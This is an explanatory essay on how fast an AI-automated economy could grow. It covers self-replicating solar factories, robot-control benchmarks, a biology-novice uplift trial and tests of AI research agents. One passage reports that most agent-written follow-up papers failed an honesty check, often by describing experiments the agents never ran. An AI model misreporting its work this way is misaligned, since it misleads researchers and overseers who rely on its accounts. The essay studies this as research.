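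Nobody has built the system, and several parts are unproven. Manufacturers don't yet make double-layer perovskite cells on a large scale. Binder assumes the panels turn 25% of sunlight into electricity, while the laboratory record for this kind of cell is 28%. Researchers have tested the catalyst he chose for the batteries for only hundreds of hours, and it would have to last a year. He used the AI model Claude to help design the system and to estimate how light each factory could be. The delivery vehicles in his design would have an energy payback time one-nineteenth that of today's trucking industry.

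Binder warns that chips, robots and vehicles may limit growth more than energy, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. He finds their limits harder to work out from basic physics. When a reader of the first part of the series suggested that advanced chips would be the main obstacle, he replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that averages for a larger industry might hide a shortage. Such averages don't measure how quickly the few companies that make the most advanced chipmaking machines could expand.

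### Three stages of growth

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, puts Binder's self-copying factories in the middle of a longer sequence.

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | Output rises about tenfold, once |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Doubling in about a year at first |
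| Nanotechnology | Machines built on a very small scale | Doubling in days or weeks |

For the first stage, Forethought multiplies three guesses to get a roughly tenfold rise in output. Good instructions might make each worker twice as productive, better planning might make firms three times as productive, and former office workers might double the number of manual workers. The planning figure comes from comparing top firms with average ones, but some top firms may be more productive because they have better equipment. Twice as many manual workers would also need more machines, so the tenfold estimate looks optimistic.

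Forethought estimates the speed of the second stage in two ways. The first is based on American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced goods worth about half the value of their physical capital, so they could replace that capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Including the cost and time of building new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI planning lowers it to about one year.

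The two groups' agreement on a doubling time of one year is weaker evidence than it seems, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its first method. Doubling in a year would also be much faster than anything robot makers have achieved. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Forethought expects growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, it thinks the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate started at one doubling a year and doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. After almost six years and 18 doublings, there would be about 260,000 times as many robots, and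 their number would be doubling in under a week.

That example assumes that costs keep falling at the same rate through all 18 doublings. Forethought's evidence for a final doubling time of days or weeks is that fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but they can't make industrial products such as computer chips or steel beams. Binder's figures suggest that even nanotechnology would need weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it long distances. If it could do everything locally, he can't rule out doubling in several days.

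### Tasks that still need people

Robots may be unable to do every task. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one. Production could then grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more people. He thinks AI would probably learn the last tasks in the meantime.

The 20-fold figure assumes that anyone can do the remaining work. If the last task is adjusting machines that make advanced chips, a former lorry driver may need years of training, and some people will never be good at it. Production could then run short of workers long before it grows 20-fold.

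Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, make a more general argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They treat tasks as complements and call the scarcest ones "weak links". Their model uses the same kind of formula as the debate over experiment compute. For two tasks with outputs A and B, one version of it is

total output = 1 ÷ (1/A + 1/B)

If A and B are both 1, total output is 0.5. If machines make A 100 times as large while people still do B at the old rate, total output rises only to 0.99. Even an infinite amount of A would only double the original output.

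Jones and Tonetti used American data to estimate how past automation affected growth, then simulated the future. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its later growth in productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital).

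If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth keeps accelerating and income becomes infinite in the model around 2060, but only once machines take over the last tasks that limit output.

Jones and Tonetti ask how quickly tasks will switch to machines, while Binder asks how fast the economy could grow after all of them have switched, so their conclusions conflict less than they appear to. The two analyses also measure different things. Haircuts and childcare provided by people could become a large share of spending and slow the growth of measured income, even if the output of steel and machines doubled every year.

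History may be a poor guide to the speed of automation, because no earlier machine could learn most human tasks. The estimates also depend on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They describe their results as preliminary, but their model shows how much a yearly doubling depends on automating nearly every task that industry needs.

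### Starting with few robots

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has many shops, offices and houses but relatively few factories for making machines, so it would first have to build more of them. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to do this without lowering anyone's standard of living. Binder tracks energy output because everything else depends on it and it is slow to expand.

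| Energy output compared with today | Time at current factory hours | Time at emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times assume that new equipment works as soon as it is made. If it instead takes half a year to start working and the economy reinvests half its output, the first doubling at emergency use takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Early delays could be longer than half a year, as Binder acknowledges. A new gas turbine now takes about five years to arrive.

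The amount of money invested at the start has a limited effect on how soon output doubles. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if 13% of national income goes into automated industry, and in about twelve years if only 0.1% does. The effect is limited because automated industry reinvests its own output and soon grows much larger than the original investment.

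### Adoption, politics and demand

Firms may also be slow to adopt robots that work well. Binder answers that slow adoption would only delay the expansion, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects firms to take on AI workers much as they hire skilled people, and notes that generative AI spread faster than personal computers or the internet.

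That works better for software than for factories, which somebody has to build or convert. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit from electricity. A similar delay wouldn't change how fast an automated economy could eventually grow, but it would matter a great deal to people waiting for what that economy could make.

Governments could also ban the expansion. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain because any country that allowed the expansion would soon be much richer and better armed than the rest. This is a political prediction and doesn't depend on the maximum growth rate.

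It is also unclear why anyone would want so much machinery. In the discussion of the first part of the series, one reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that countries might build weapons against one another, or that leaders might try to remake the world to fit an ideology, and that neither has an obvious stopping point. The first reader objected that these are special cases, not how economies normally work. Binder points out that growth could remain fast with more ordinary aims. If half of all output went to consumers, the economy and people's consumption would both still double every 20 months.

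A maximum growth rate is therefore not a forecast. Someone who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The calculation does greatly weaken one argument against rapid growth, which is that factories and power plants would take decades to copy themselves even with unlimited robot labour.

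### How long would each technology take to develop?

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra has argued that within a year or two of starting work, superhuman AI agents would probably invent spacecraft that travel at near light speed, or machines that build things molecule by molecule. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes this claim but objects that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, and rarely about how difficult such inventions are.

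Epoch AI suggests that some researchers estimate this for one technology at a time, in three steps.

1. Choose a technology and define it exactly, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would need, or what resources it would have to use.

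Engineers have sometimes judged future technologies well in this way. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay radio and television around the world about 19 years before such a system was practical. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that the method might look much worse if failures were counted too.

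Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superhuman AI would think of. Epoch AI proposes first considering an easier case, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter AIs surely could too. If they couldn't, people who expect such machines soon would at least have to say which extra ability would let smarter AIs build them.

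Epoch AI knows of only one public example of this kind of work, Binder's solar design. It covers only part of the third step, because it estimates how fast the finished system could spread but not how long AI would take to develop it. Developers would have to find out, for instance, whether the thin panels survive a year outdoors. They could speed up the wear with extra heat, light and moisture, but they would first need to know that these tests predict wear in ordinary weather. The most direct check would be to leave some panels outside for a year, during which the system in Binder's model could double more than 20 times.

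## Robots, laboratory skill and judgement without a clear test

Binder's yearly doubling depends on robots that can do any physical job in a mine, in a factory or on a building site, which robots in 2026 can't do. AI systems that write excellent software also still choose poor experiments. Faster thinking alone doesn't fix either problem. It doesn't help a robot detect whether a screw has caught its thread, and a researcher who can't tell which questions matter will only answer unimportant ones faster.

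### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox, and he explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and the clumsy ones tended to die, so brains became extremely good at these skills. People don't notice the work their brains do to pick up a cup, so it feels easy. Abstract reasoning is far younger, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

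This also explains why early robots were so poor. A programmer can write down the rules of algebra, but nobody can write down exactly how they keep hold of a wet glass. Today's neural networks learn from examples instead of written rules, so Moravec's observation is less of an obstacle than it was in 1988, and the difficulty now is finding the right examples.

### What a child sees and what a language model reads

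Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that text alone contains too little information for human-level intelligence. He started with a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading for eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to get through that. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and has about two million nerve fibres running from the eyes to the brain. If each fibre carries ten bytes a second, the child has received

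58 million × 2 million × 10 = about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is more than 50 times as much data as the language model received. In later talks LeCun assumed only one byte per fibre per second and a larger collection of text, which made the two amounts roughly equal. The ratio therefore depends heavily on a guess about how much data each nerve fibre carries.

A common objection is that most of what a child sees is redundant, because a wall looks the same from one second to the next. Video compression can make a film 100 times smaller with little visible loss. At that rate, the child's 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes would shrink to less than the language model's text, although text can be compressed too. LeCun replies that redundancy is useful, because a learner can only predict the next moment from the last one if the world is regular. He is right that a child would learn nothing from pure noise, but he doesn't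 show how much a child learns from the extra bytes. Blind children also learn to reason and to use their hands without this visual data.

Raw video is plentiful. LeCun notes that people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube in about half an hour. But a video of a hand closing on a cup doesn't record how hard the fingers squeeze. A child can squeeze things and find out what happens, just as a biologist can learn more by switching off a gene than by watching an undisturbed cell. Robots need records of movements together with their results, and far fewer of those exist.

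### How well robots work now

Most new robot controllers are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the American company Physical Intelligence. It learned from human demonstrations, robots' own attempts (including failures), videos of people and material from the internet. The company says the controller can make espresso, fold laundry and peel vegetables without extra training for each task, and can follow instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen.

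It also folded a T-shirt using a type of robot that had never been trained to fold laundry. It did this about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts by remote control. However, people get better after their first attempt, and these are the developer's own tests.

Public tests have given lower numbers. RoboChallenge runs standard tabletop tasks on real robots. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that its model succeeded in 33.6% of attempts across 11 of these tasks, compared with 12.7% for π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model from 2025. The StarVLA-α model scored 54.5 for partial progress, so the robot often got some way through a task before failing.

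Long tasks are especially hard because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a ten-step job without a mistake 35% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 90%.

General-purpose AI models can now control robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks without retraining it. Where demonstrations were available, the model could study them beforehand and write itself notes and small programs. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark that demands precise handling, it succeeded 81.9% of the time when allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. That was about three times its success rate at the usual limit. It often noticed that an action had failed and tried something else.

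In an earlier test, Astra had no robot training and a simpler way of controlling the arm. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time on RoboDojo, more than any specialised robot model then listed, but almost never on tasks that needed precision.

Real robots can't retry as freely, since a dropped glass stays broken and motors wear out. The Astra team tried eight robot set-ups, including a humanoid. Picking up objects from a table went well, but soft materials, precise contact and long tasks remained difficult. The model also had trouble detecting whether it had succeeded.

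Robots are usually slower than people as well. The Chinese company UBTech told the *Financial Times* in early 2026 that its newest humanoids were 30–50% as productive as people, and only at a few jobs, such as stacking boxes. A robot working around the clock at that rate does seven to 12 hours of human work a day. The $30,000 robot in Binder's calculation would then pay for itself in 12 to 20 weeks instead of six. So slowness alone is a fairly small problem for his argument, as long as the robot can do the job reliably.

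Even an AI that writes much faster than people can think too slowly to control a robot well. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) lists high costs and slow responses as limits on using general models for robot control. In one of the Astra team's tests, the simulated world kept moving while the model thought, so what it had seen could be out of date by the time the robot acted. The model also lost track of the side effects of its actions, such as a refrigerator door it had left open.

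Developers can get round some of this by having a large model plan while a small, fast one controls the movements. The Astra team got better results when Astra checked and corrected π0.5's proposed movements, but the frequent checks were expensive.

### Better control or better machines?

Binder argues that robots are held back by poor control rather than poor hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Binder reasons that if people can do skilled work with such simple machines, an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot.

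The RoboDojo results support him. Astra's success rate roughly tripled when it had ten times the usual number of steps, even though the simulated robot was the same. The robot's body therefore can't have been what stopped it in most of the shorter attempts. This is weaker evidence about real machines, whose grippers slip and whose joints wear out.

If remote control were as good as using one's hands, firms in rich countries could hire people in poorer ones to run their kitchens and warehouses from abroad. Few firms use it for such ordinary work, and Binder writes that it was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. The cost of the machines and the delay in long-distance signals explain part of this, and an AI next to the robot would avoid the delay. But people also tend to work more slowly through a machine. Binder's examples show that remote-controlled machines can do skilled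 work, but not that they can do most work quickly and cheaply.

The step from doing remote jobs to controlling robots is also less certain than Binder suggests. He says that remote work such as animation and mechanical engineering already requires real-time control and physical prediction. But an engineer can stop to think about a drawing, while a robot catching a falling cup has to act before it lands. Astra is very good at computer work but still struggles when its surroundings change while it is thinking. This doesn't refute Binder, because his claim is about an AI that can do every remote job, and he wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to that.

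### Can AI teach laboratory skill?

An AI without a good robot can still give instructions to people, as in the first stage of industrial growth that Forethought describes. Laboratory work is hard to direct this way because much of the skill is hard to put into words.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models. The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without help from experienced staff. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

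The main measure was whether participants completed a set of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues had planned the study expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did.

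The results give mixed evidence on whether tacit skill was what held people back. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that it was. But growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends so much on practised technique, was fairly easy. More than half of the internet group managed it, as did 69% of the AI group, who also succeeded about six days sooner. AI helped less with a task that depended on choosing the right materials, because the models often made factual mistakes, which better models could avoid without having a sense of touch.

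The models also date from mid-2025 and are now more than a year old. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although one might have shown what was going wrong. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn novices into skilled technicians in eight weeks, but weak evidence about what current models could do or how much they could help a trained biologist.

### Why training needs a score

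A researcher growing cells in a dish can see fairly quickly whether the technique worked. Many of the most important research tasks have no such test, including choosing a question, deciding when the evidence is good enough and knowing when to give up on an idea.

This matters because training on successful attempts works only as well as the grader that picks them out. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are good. The table shows what happens if a grader, whether a person or a program, keeps the attempts it judges good.

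| How often the grader is right | Good attempts kept | Bad attempts kept | Share of kept attempts that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 1.2 | 75% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 4.8 | 33% |
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 25% |

A perfect grader gives the model only good examples to learn from. A grader that is right 60% of the time barely improves on the original 25%. If its mistakes are random, developers can partly make up for them with many more attempts. If it consistently gives higher scores to long and confident answers, more training will make the answers longer and more confident, but not better.

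Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear scores. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that this can make them overstate how well AI will do in practice, but that they can also understate it because they tend to give the AI little time and money.

### AI agents on unanswered research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer test of research ability. They gave an AI agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of AI use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

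Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents did all of the engineering. They read the literature, fixed broken computers and ran hundreds of experiments, needing people only for practical matters such as a software bug and a deadline extension. The original authors still clearly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

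The agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents handled difficulties badly. They tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious ones within hours and never started again with a new approach. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When an AI reviewer repeatedly told them that their drafts weren't good enough, they mostly added caveats.

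More speed would have helped very little, because the agents already had unused time and money. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had done the work. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a superintelligence. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but they haven't tested the newest models.

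A larger test had an equally poor result. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, to suggest follow-ups to existing papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check for honesty and reliability, often because they described work the agent had never done.

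The strict standard explains part of this, because missing a single condition was enough to fail. The newest models also did much better on the honesty check. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 of 15 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol on six, while six of the nine agents never passed it. But Astra was also the grader, so its score may be too high.

In everyday research, people can step in before an agent goes too far wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between January and July 2026, the company's agents became more successful at tasks its researchers gave them. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so an agent may finish its part in minutes and then wait until a person is free. The figure counts a one-line correction the same as major help, so it doesn't show how much human time the agents needed.

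High-level planning is a tiny part of what these agents write, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. This could be because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. It is also unclear how much this slows AI development. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known score, which agents already do well.

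### Can AI learn judgement?

Larger models seem to propose better research ideas. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language AI and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments. A separate AI agent then tried to run all 415 proposals, and three AI models judged the results. About three in five of the larger models' proposals were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five for the smaller models. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, produced two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the original paper in non-obvious ways.

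The models were less good at choosing among their own ideas. Their favourite proposal matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke couldn't show it was a better choice than the first proposal they wrote. The judges were also AI models, so they may share some of the models' blind spots.

Developers can also train judgement directly where past results show which choices were good. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model on pairs of research ideas, using published results to show which idea in each pair had worked better. On new pairs about language AI, the model picked the better idea 64% of the time. Human experts did so 49% of the time, which is about chance, and leading models without this training did about the same. Some of what people call good judgement may therefore be easier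 to beat than it sounds. But choosing between two ideas that somebody already thought worth testing is much easier than coming up with a good question.

Another approach is to break a vague judgement into smaller questions that a grader can answer, as the scientists in *Into the Unknown* did with their lists of conditions. Developers could use such lists for training. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment might also be useful, since they found many of the same faults as the human experts. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so nobody knows whether they can recognise a good one. DeBardeleben cites a test of ways to rank scientific hypotheses. A method based on the model's own confidence did better than asking an AI judge, but was still far from reliable.

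### Lasting limits or a stage in development?

Both gaps have narrowed since 2024. In 2024, robot controllers mostly needed training for each task and often failed in new surroundings. By 2026, π0.7 could use some unfamiliar kitchen appliances, and a general-purpose model could beat specialised ones on many simulated tasks. Research agents went from needing help with much of the programming to doing all the engineering for a conference paper. Progress in judgement is harder to measure because there is no clear test for it, which also makes judgement harder to train.

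No law of physics prevents either gap from closing, since people handle delicate objects and choose good research questions with a brain that uses about 20 watts. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that Narayanan, a co-author of the Kirgis paper and one of the better-known sceptics about rapid progress, is "very open" to the possibility that the limits on judgement and creativity will shift quickly.

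Robots could also gain experience much faster than children do. In 16 hours, a thousand robots working continuously would collect 16,000 hours of experience, as much as LeCun's four-year-old. That experience would be most useful if the robots did many different things, because a thousand robots folding the same shirt would learn little more than one robot would.

Even with perfect control, a robot can't move as fast as an AI can compute. An arm that moves ten times faster carries 100 times as much kinetic energy, so it spills liquids and does far more damage when it hits something. Laboratories can do more work at once by using more arms, as automated laboratories already do, but each delicate operation will still take time.

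The wait for results is again the hardest delay to avoid when a model is learning judgement. A model can learn quickly from old research because the results are already known, but someone still has to test the model's own unusual ideas.
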